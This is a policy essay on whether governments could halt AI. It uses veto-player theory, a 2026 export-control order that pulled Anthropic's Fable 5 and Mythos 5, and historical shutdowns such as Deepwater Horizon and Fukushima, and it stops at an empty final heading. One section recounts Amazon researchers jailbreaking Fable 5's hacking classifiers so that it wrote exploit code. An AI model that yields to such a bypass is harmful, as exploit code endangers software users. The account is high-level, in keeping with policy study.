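In 2020, many governments closed businesses under existing public health and emergency laws. The United States has no comparable law for AI. But on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users around the world lost access that evening. The department lifted its order 18 days later.

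### Why orders are quicker than laws and easier to undo

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) explains why governments find it hard to change the law. A veto player is a person or body that has to agree before policy can change. An American law normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. In a European coalition government, each governing party is usually a veto player. A new policy can pass only if all the veto players prefer it to the existing one. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that meet this condition the winset. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset but can't enlarge it.

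Suppose AI policy runs from 0 (no restrictions) to 10 (a complete halt), and existing policy is at 1. The president's ideal policy is 8, the House's is 4 and the Senate's is 3. Each accepts any policy closer to its ideal than existing policy is.

| Veto player | Ideal policy | Policies it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| President | 8 | 1 to 10 |
| House | 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Senate | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| All three together | | 1 to 5 |

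The president would accept a halt, but nothing above 5 can pass. Removing the House's veto would make no difference, because the Senate is harder to satisfy. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and it is why counting veto players can mislead. If a disaster moved only the Senate, from 3 to 6, the House would become the obstacle, and nothing above 7 could pass.

A president with the legal power to act alone could move policy straight to 8. Congress could pass a law overturning the order, but if the president vetoed it, an override would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The order is vulnerable because it depends on one person. It could end in a day if the president or a successor came to prefer 2. A law set at 4 would survive the same change, because 4 is the House's ideal policy and the House would refuse to repeal it.

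Tsebelis tested his theory on laws about working hours and conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with few veto players passed significant laws more often than countries with many, which passed mostly minor ones. He also expects judges and officials to act more independently where legislators are deadlocked, though he has less evidence for officials than for judges. American AI policy in June 2026 fits that expectation. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so the Commerce Department used a 2018 law.

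### What a US president could use against an AI service

| Power | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requiring a license to export sensitive technology or release it to foreign nationals | Officials had not treated remote use of software as an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking dealings that involve foreign interests in a declared emergency | It exempts "informational materials", and judges used that exemption to block a TikTok ban in 2020 |
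| Communications Act (1934) | Closing or taking over communications networks in a war or under threat of one | No president has tried it on the internet |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Making companies give priority to orders for national defense | Congress wrote it to obtain goods, not to stop a service |
| Purchasing rules | Stopping federal agencies and contractors from using a product | Other customers can keep using it |

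The Trump administration had tried the last of these on Anthropic a few months earlier, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued, and in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

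None of these powers plainly covers a halt to AI development, and a president can't invent one. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson added a test that judges still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

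The June 2 executive order on advanced AI shows the effect of this limit. It asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, but did not require it. An article in the legal publication Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without relying on a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

A disaster would probably make judges more willing to defer to the president, but it would not give him legal authority he lacks. Truman lost the steel case even though the country was at war. Judges can also rule while an emergency continues, as one did in 2010 when he blocked the moratorium on deepwater drilling. But they are slower than an official who can act by sending a letter. The steel case moved unusually fast, and the companies still took about three weeks to win their first ruling and eight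 to win the final one.

### Powers in Europe and China

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power Congress has not given the president. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, so it would not need a new law after a disaster, though its procedures suit an investigation better than a shutdown in one evening. It should also learn of a disaster quickly, because the EU's voluntary code for developers calls for a report within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

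China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's emergency system has four phases: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. Official guidance from September 2025 applies these phases to generative AI and sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. Developers of many public chatbots must also register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and regulators can suspend a service for serious violations.

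Chinese officials thus face fewer legal obstacles to a shutdown than American ones. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that China also require developers to test for catastrophic risks and plan how to respond to them. Officials who don't recognize an emergency, or who want the technology for themselves, are unlikely to use their legal power to order a shutdown.

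### How the government shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 9. They are the same underlying system, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that would use it to defend software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

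Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around some of those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about the problem. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. According to Fortune (2026), it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or because the White House had asked.

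Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

These calls reached a government that already distrusted Anthropic. Besides the Pentagon dispute, officials were unhappy about who could use an earlier Mythos model. They had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

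On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

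Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Older Claude models and all of its rivals' models stayed online.

### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the jailbreak was narrow and that, in the examples Anthropic had seen, the technique found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that recalling every model with a similar weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

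Anthropic's later tests supported part of its case. It tried eight other models on the exploit, and all of them could write the same demonstration as Fable 5, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted.

Officials saw a more serious threat. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety by refusing to fix or withdraw it. An official told Axios that no rival model was as capable as Mythos. The government's claims were hard to check because it had given Anthropic only spoken evidence of the jailbreak.

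Both sides may have been partly right. A weaker model could have produced everything Amazon's researchers obtained. But a gap in Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying because the model was better at hacking than its rivals. The government had to decide whether a small gap suggested larger ones. Anthropic said nobody had yet found a jailbreak that gave general access to the model's dangerous abilities.

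### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department normally restricts a technology by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. A former State Department lawyer writes in Just Security that the department had sent such letters before, but never one this broad.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power in the 2018 law to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets officials require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks Fable's reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing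 such a risk. But the second power concerns particular countries, and the letter covered Canadians and Germans as well as Russians.

The larger difficulty is that Fable's users never received the model. They sent prompts to a computer that Anthropic controlled and got answers back. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to some remote use. The bill suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power. That is weaker evidence than in the steel case, where Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories.

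*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable's answers could help a foreign user build hacking tools, those answers might be controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not name the controlled items those answers would help build.

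The government could also have argued that access eventually gives away the technology. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But export rules let companies share a finished program with foreign nationals in the United States even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct its source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn ordinary use of a model into an export.

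No court settled the question. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that had employees in Canada and used Fable 5, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. The next company to receive such a letter will therefore have to obey it or test the law, risking prosecution if it loses.

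### What Anthropic agreed to

Talks between Anthropic and the government had stalled by June 16. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

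In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for official tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily someone could find them.

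Lutnick described the bargain more broadly in a letter quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. He said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". In return for getting its products back, the company gave the government some influence over models that did not yet exist.

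### Proof of state power

The shutdown is strong evidence that an American government can overrule a leading AI company quickly. Anthropic obeyed in less than five hours without first going to court. The government also acted without a disaster. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but Anthropic knew of no harm from it. The public learned about the danger only after the government had acted, so public pressure can't explain the decision.

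The effects also outlasted the order. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers because the government had asked it to, without needing a letter. A person familiar with the events had predicted such compliance, telling Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, argued that the voluntary system of June 2 had become compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning institute, reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and noted that officials reportedly completed the system's details in August but didn't publish them.

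An unpublished system gives officials wide discretion, but it also makes the power less dependable for anyone who wants a halt, because a president can restrict or release a model without giving reasons. Critics suspected that hostility to Anthropic had driven the June order more than fear of its models had. If they were right, a developer on better terms with the White House might have kept an equally dangerous model online.

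### Proof that a halt cannot last

Others think the order failed. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in the magazine Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that it did little for security because GPT-5.5 remained available. In a British government test, GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An earlier Mythos model had succeeded more often, but both models could do it. The order also took a useful tool away from people defending software and gave OpenAI an advantage.

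The essay compares the order to American controls on encryption software in the 1990s, which the government relaxed once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. This comparison is weak because anyone could copy an encryption program, whereas Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, and the company could switch it off everywhere. Copying would be a serious problem for a ban on models that people can download, but it had nothing to do with why the June order ended.

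The order ended because both sides wanted a deal. Anthropic was losing business and preparing to sell shares to the public. Rozenshtein pointed out that the government also had reason to hurry, because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Officials may have decided they had what they wanted, or they may have been looking for a way to end the order. The public record fits either explanation, so the order's 18-day duration doesn't show how long the government could have kept it in place.

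### Why a general halt would be harder

Anthropic's allies and competitors gave it little help. One of its largest investors had raised the alarm, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat beside Trump at an international summit on June 17 but said nothing publicly about the dispute. The following week, when the restrictions reached OpenAI, he said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". This is only one case, but it fits the expectation that developers would resist an order covering all of them.

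The legal basis would also be weaker. Export law is about foreigners, and the letter became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. Developers now have a strong reason to find out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised businesses to identify which staff and contractors were foreign nationals. If AI companies do the same with their customers, an identical letter would leave the model running for Americans.

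Such a letter also wouldn't stop an American developer from training a more powerful model. It could slow the work by cutting off foreign employees, who make up a large part of the research staff at the leading AI companies, but those employees might be the ones who know how to fix the fault. A president who wanted to stop training altogether would need authority that export law doesn't clearly provide.

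Congress could supply that authority. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would do so for some emergencies. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with clear standards. Such a law would give a shutdown order a better chance in court. But if it left the decision to the president, as emergency laws usually do, the president could still end a shutdown as easily as Lutnick ended his. To prevent that, Congress would have to write the halt into law and require another vote to lift it, and its veto players are least likely to let that kind of measure through.

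## The Deepwater Horizon drilling moratorium and its early end

In 2010 the US government had clear legal power to halt deepwater drilling, but it has no such clear power over AI development. A law governing the seabed beyond state waters lets the interior secretary suspend offshore work that threatens serious harm to people, property or the environment. Secretary Ken Salazar used that power less than six weeks after an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Keeping the halt in place was harder. A judge blocked it after 25 days, a senator from the president's party fought it, and Salazar lifted it seven weeks before it was due to end.

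### From the explosion to the end of the ban

The Deepwater Horizon rig was working for BP in almost 5,000 feet of water when it exploded on April 20, killing 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. That August, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, chair of the Senate Small Business Committee, cited an estimate of 4.9 million barrels. A federal judge later used 3.19 million to calculate BP's penalties, which is still about twelve times what the Exxon Valdez spilled.

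| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20, 2010 | Deepwater Horizon explodes |
| May 28 | Salazar suspends the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months |
| June 22 | A federal judge blocks the suspension |
| July 12 | Salazar issues a new suspension, to run until November 30 |
| July 15 | BP stops the flow of oil |
| September 19 | BP seals the well permanently |
| September 30 | The Interior Department issues new safety rules |
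| October 12 | Salazar lifts the suspension |
| February 28, 2011 | The department approves the first deepwater well under the new rules |

The moratorium was narrow. It stopped work on 33 wells being drilled from floating rigs and froze permits for new ones, but wells already in production kept running. The Gulf supplied 31% of American oil at the time, according to the court ruling on the moratorium, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (Feldman, 2010), so stopping production there would have hurt drivers all over the country. The moratorium mainly hurt the people who drilled new wells and their suppliers.

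### Why a judge blocked it

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for deepwater rigs, sued on June 7 with about 40 other companies. Judge Martin Feldman ruled that Salazar had probably failed to explain why he was using his power to halt drilling so broadly, not that he lacked that power. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. American agencies have to show a rational connection between the facts they find and the action they take, and he could not find one between a failure on one rig and a ban on all 33.

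The government did have some evidence about other rigs. In one study, the shear rams, which are meant to cut the drill pipe and seal a runaway well, had failed on three of six rigs. Feldman replied that flaws in some equipment did not show that all of it was flawed. He also noted that most of the other rigs had passed inspections since the explosion, and that the department's safety report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet, but the ban began at 500 feet. He added that Salazar had apparently not considered suspending rigs individually until they met new standards.

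A lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice used a different comparison. He said in Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. Deepwater rigs were closer to a single model of airplane than to airplanes in general, because a handful of manufacturers made the blowout preventers (the stacks of valves and rams that seal a well) for the whole industry. But the government had not made that argument in May.

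Haste had also damaged the moratorium's credibility. The safety report's summary recommended a six-month moratorium and then stated that seven engineering experts had reviewed the report's recommendations. The experts had reviewed its safety proposals, but nobody had asked them about the moratorium, and several opposed it. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010) traces the misleading wording to an edit by White House staff, who returned the text in the early hours of the day the report came out. Officials said they had not meant to mislead anyone, and Salazar apologized to the experts. Feldman cited the episode as a reason to doubt the whole process, and House Republicans were still investigating it more than two years later.

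### The second moratorium

Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order. The new order was the same "in scope and substance" as the old one, according to the appeals court in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), but it came with a much fuller explanation.

In that explanation, *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, Salazar (2010) described problems that every operator shared. Tests had found faults in the blowout preventers on BP's relief wells, and rigs across the industry used similar parts. A House subcommittee had found that five major oil companies were no better prepared for a large spill than BP. Nobody had equipment that could quickly contain a deepwater blowout, and the ships and crews needed to clean up another spill were busy with this one. Salazar conceded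 that 27 of 29 rigs had passed inspection without infractions, but pointed out that Deepwater Horizon had passed its last inspections too.

Feldman was skeptical because nearly everything in the new order had been available to Salazar in May. He later held the department in contempt for evading his injunction and awarded the companies about $530,000 in costs. The appeals court reversed the contempt ruling in 2013, with one judge dissenting, because the injunction had never forbidden a new moratorium. No court ruled on whether the second moratorium was lawful.

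During the 20 days between the injunction and the second order, companies were legally free to drill, but the appeals judges saw no sign that they were about to. The threat of a new moratorium kept the rigs idle. At a meeting on June 28, an official told industry representatives that one was coming, and an executive who was there took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting.

### Who pressed for the end

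Opposition began while the oil was still flowing. Louisiana's Republican governor, Bobby Jindal, wrote to Obama and Salazar on June 2, five days after the first order. The plaintiffs that Feldman lists by name ran ships, shipyards and supply bases, and together employed more than 11,875 people. They probably had more reason than the big oil companies to want the ban ended quickly, because supply ships earn nothing while idle, whereas the oil would still be under the seabed when the ban ended.

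The largest protest took place in Lafayette, Louisiana, on July 21, six days after BP capped the well. *Taking a Stand Against the Moratorium* (Van Ryan, 2010), written for the oil industry's main lobby group, puts attendance at about 11,000. The state oil and gas association organized the protest, some employers encouraged their workers to attend, and the first 3,000 people were promised free T-shirts. But the anger was real. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010), one in four Louisianans had a livelihood tied to the oil industry. A machinist at the rally thought the moratorium endangered the local economy more than drilling endangered the environment. About a dozen people demonstrated on the other side, including a radio host whose relatives worked on rigs and had told her about the shortcuts companies took.

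Louisiana, which had suffered some of the worst damage from the spill, became the center of resistance to the moratorium. Governor Bobby Jindal's popularity rose after the disaster. He argued that inspectors could watch the rigs more closely while drilling continued, and that Louisiana should not have to choose between its coast and its jobs.

Landrieu, a Democrat, had more direct leverage over a Democratic president. In September she placed a hold on Jacob Lew, Obama's nominee for budget director, which made it hard for the Senate to vote on him. She kept the hold in place when Salazar lifted the moratorium. Roll Call's *OMB Nominee Confirmed After Landrieu Ends Hold* (2010) reports that she called the lifting a "good start" and waited to see how the administration handled permits. She released the hold on November 18, after Salazar promised to visit Louisiana and explain to the industry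 how to get permits.

### The jobs that mostly survived

Predictions of mass unemployment were central to the campaign but largely wrong. *New Study* (Van Ryan, 2010), written for the same lobby group, reported that on September 21 the economist Joseph Mason put the Gulf region's losses at 19,536 jobs. That month, the federal government estimated a temporary loss of up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs.

Measured losses were smaller. In late August, Broder and Krauss (2010) reported in *The New York Times* that oil-related unemployment claims along the coast were in the hundreds and that only 2 of the 33 rigs had left for other countries. In January 2011, a business development group for the New Orleans area acknowledged that the big losses it had expected had not happened.

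The most careful study is the economist Joseph Aldy's *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2014), which compared employment and wages in the affected coastal areas with those elsewhere. Both rose in Louisiana's coastal parishes, especially the most oil-dependent ones. Employment fell along parts of Florida's Gulf coast, which had little drilling but a good deal of tourism.

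Aldy measured the combined effect of the spill, the ban and the cleanup, so his result doesn't show that the moratorium itself was harmless. The cleanup employed more than 45,000 people at its peak, many of them hired in Louisiana. The companies also behaved as if the halt would be short. They repaired their rigs and kept skilled workers on the payroll, according to the federal study reported by WBUR (2010). A ban with no end date would have given them much less reason to do so, and the predictions might have been more accurate.

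### What outlasted the moratorium

Drilling did not restart when Salazar lifted the ban after four and a half months. Each well still needed a permit, and each operator now had to show that it could get containment equipment quickly after a blowout. Its chief executive also had to certify that it was following all the rules. Some companies called the new requirements a "de facto moratorium". In early December, Hornbeck's crews were painting their ships because they had no other work, according to Associated Press' *US Drilling Decisions Ripple On 2 Coasts* (2010). In February 2011, Feldman ordered the department to decide on five overdue applications within 30 days. Later that month, the department approved its first deepwater well since the disaster, which Noble Energy had been drilling when the moratorium began about nine months earlier.

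Salazar also broke up the regulator, the Minerals Management Service. It had sold drilling rights, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules, so it gained from the drilling it was supposed to restrain. By October 2011, three separate bodies had taken over these jobs.

The new safety rules covered well design, cementing, blowout preventers and worker training. The Obama administration added stricter requirements for controlling wells in 2016, the Trump administration loosened them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. Officials made these rules without Congress, so later officials could change them the same way.

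Congress did little to make the reforms permanent. In July 2010, the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that would have removed the $75 million cap on an oil company's liability for spill damages, but the Senate never voted on it. The main law Congress passed, in 2012, sent most of the money from the spill's water pollution fines to the Gulf states. By 2019, the Gulf was producing more oil than ever.

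### Was it meant to end early?

There is a good case that the moratorium did what Salazar intended. He had always described it as a pause. The July order allowed for an earlier end if drilling became safe enough, and he listed what had to improve: safety standards, blowout containment and the supply of cleanup equipment. By October the well was sealed, the cleanup crews were becoming available and the department had issued new rules. On the day of the Lafayette rally, four major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a system to contain future blowouts. Landrieu kept her hold, which also suggests that Salazar had not simply given her what she wanted.

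But he lifted the ban before anyone knew exactly why the blowout preventer had failed. In July, he had written that not knowing this was an unacceptable risk. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the decision premature for that reason. The new containment system wasn't ready either. In January 2011, the president's commission on the disaster concluded that its root causes were systemic and could lead to another disaster without major reform. Feldman had asked for this kind of finding, and it came three months after the moratorium ended.

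On balance, the planned-pause reading explains more. With midterm elections approaching, political pressure may have brought the end date forward by a few weeks, but the department kept real conditions and enforced them through permits. Either way, the protective coalition stayed together, accepted a temporary halt and stricter rules, and kept its business.

### What a pause in AI development would inherit

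A fixed term would probably make an AI pause easier to bear, as it did for the rig operators and for businesses in 2020. But Salazar could name things that engineers could build or finish within months. Nobody can promise a method for reliably controlling advanced AI by a given date, so a six-month pause might end before one exists. Tying the pause's end to specific safety tests would at least give developers a reason to pay for the safety work, as the oil companies paid for containment.

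Like offshore drilling in Lafayette, data center construction employs many people in places such as Northern Virginia and Texas, and a senator from Virginia or Texas could hold up a nomination as Landrieu did. Resistance to a moratorium might be weaker than it was in Louisiana, because most data centers need few workers once they are running and many of their neighbors dislike them. It could also begin before anyone had lost a job, since forecasts of job losses increased opposition in 2010 long before they proved wrong.

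In court, developers would ask Feldman's question about airplanes. The government would need evidence that a dangerous failure came from something the leading models share, such as their training methods, and would do better to collect it before a disaster. Some of that evidence may come from the companies. Anthropic's finding that other models could write the same exploit as Fable 5 was a good argument against singling out one company, but it would help the government defend a general halt.

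A court victory for AI developers would also take effect much faster than Hornbeck's did. Restarting a deepwater rig was expensive, and each new well required a permit, so officials could delay drilling even after they lost in court or lifted the ban. No US law requires a permit to train an AI model, so if a judge blocked a pause, developers could resume training the same day on chips they already had.

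## Whether society can do without the technology: the role of substitutes

Salazar could stop deepwater drilling for months because existing wells kept pumping and drivers hardly noticed. Halting a technology that people use every day is harder, and a halt after a disaster may last only if something else can do the same work at a bearable cost. If that is right, an AI disaster would lead to a lasting halt only if people had a workable alternative.

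The more of a technology a government withdraws, the harder it is to find a substitute. An airline that loses one model of airliner can fly another. If governments grounded all airliners, travelers would need trains and ships, though some who only wanted to talk to someone could make a video call. A company that loses its customer service chatbot can switch to another vendor's. If it loses AI altogether, it can go back to human staff and older software, or improve its product so that fewer customers need help.

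### An airliner, an airship and a refrigerant

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world grounded the model within three days of the second crash, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. Airlines had fewer than 400 of the planes, so they canceled some flights and kept older aircraft in service. Passengers were safer on those aircraft, which didn't have the software. When the pandemic began, airlines had more planes than they could fill. But they could not have managed without the MAX forever, because Boeing's main rival, Airbus, already had years of orders to work through. The MAX returned to service after Boeing changed the software.

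The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, in front of newsreel cameras, and 36 people died. Airships never carried passengers across the Atlantic again. The crash of the US Navy airship Akron had killed 73 people four years earlier without ending passenger airship flights, but by 1937 airplanes were close to replacing airships. Flying boats were already carrying passengers across the Pacific, and Pan American started a regular passenger service across the Atlantic in 1939. The case fits the hypothesis but is a weak test of it, because only one company still ran passenger airships and airplanes would probably have put it out of business anyway.

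Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators and many spray cans when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Countries agreed in 1987 to halve production and later to end it, which rich countries mostly did by 1996. Good substitutes were not on sale in 1985. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on them around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them unless governments acted. It resumed the work in 1986, when regulation looked likely. Governments let makers of asthma inhalers keep using CFCs for years because patients had no good alternative.

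The history of CFCs shows that an industry can be right that no substitute exists and still develop one within a few years. An AI halt might similarly create a market for narrower systems, each built for one job, if those turned out to be safer. But substitutes can bring new problems. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced many CFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so countries later agreed at Kigali to limit them too.

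### Japan's reactors go off and come back

An earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The country had 54 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident*, and by May 2012 all of them were off. Parliament never voted to shut them down. Some stopped during the earthquake, and the others stopped one by one for routine maintenance, which the rules required about every 13 months. Restarting them needed the approval of national officials and, by custom, the consent of local leaders, so the kind of veto points that usually protect a technology kept the reactors off.

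Nuclear power supplied 26% of Japan's electricity in 2010. Utilities replaced it within months because they had spare capacity at gas, oil and coal plants, and the government ordered large users in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to cut their peak demand by 15% in the summer of 2011. *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance* (Proctor, 2026) identifies imported liquefied gas as the replacement for the lost output. The government estimated that replacement fuel cost about ¥3.6 trillion (roughly $36 billion) in fiscal 2013.

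The shutdown also led to deaths. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), a study of 21 large cities by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, found that electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, people used less heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the rate of extra deaths was the same elsewhere. By comparison, officials have attributed one death to radiation from the accident and more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster, including evacuation. Help with heating bills might have prevented some of the deaths from cold.

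The government restarted two reactors at the Oi plant in the summer of 2012. As Kim (2017) recounts, politicians who wanted to abandon nuclear power did badly in that December's election, and the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party won by a landslide. The Oi reactors stopped again in September 2013, and Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years while a new regulator checked plants against stricter standards.

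Fifteen Japanese reactors had restarted by July 2026. They account for 14.6 of the 33.1 gigawatts of capacity in Japan's remaining fleet of 33 reactors, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. World Nuclear Association's *Japan* lists 18 that still need permission. Nuclear power supplies only 8–9% of Japan's electricity, by Proctor's figures. The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, reports that Japan has generated less electricity from gas every year since 2017 as reactors have restarted and solar power has grown.

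Electricity demand from AI has become one of the arguments for bringing reactors back in Japan. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), a survey by the website Nippon.com, reports that the government expects data centers for generative AI to use more electricity. It also reports that the government's February 2025 energy plan called for the fullest use of existing reactors. In June 2026 the industry ministry went further and proposed replacing up to five old reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors* (2026).

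The recovery is still fragile. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake-safety data for its Hamaoka plant. Its president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there.

### Germany's phase-out and what it cost

Germany had 17 reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident. Days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest to shut down for three months. An eighth was already out of service, and none of the eight restarted. In June 2011 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

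Coal replaced much of Germany's lost nuclear power in the early years. *Out of phase*, by Deschenes, describes how he, Stephen Jarvis and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, even though Germany was building wind and solar power quickly. They estimate the cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 draft of the study, which gave a higher total cost, estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year.

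In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people remember nuclear accidents but can't trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. A halt is easier to sustain when the harm from a substitute, such as coal, is hard to see. An AI halt would lack this advantage, because users would notice the missing service at once.

### Did politics or substitutes decide the outcome?

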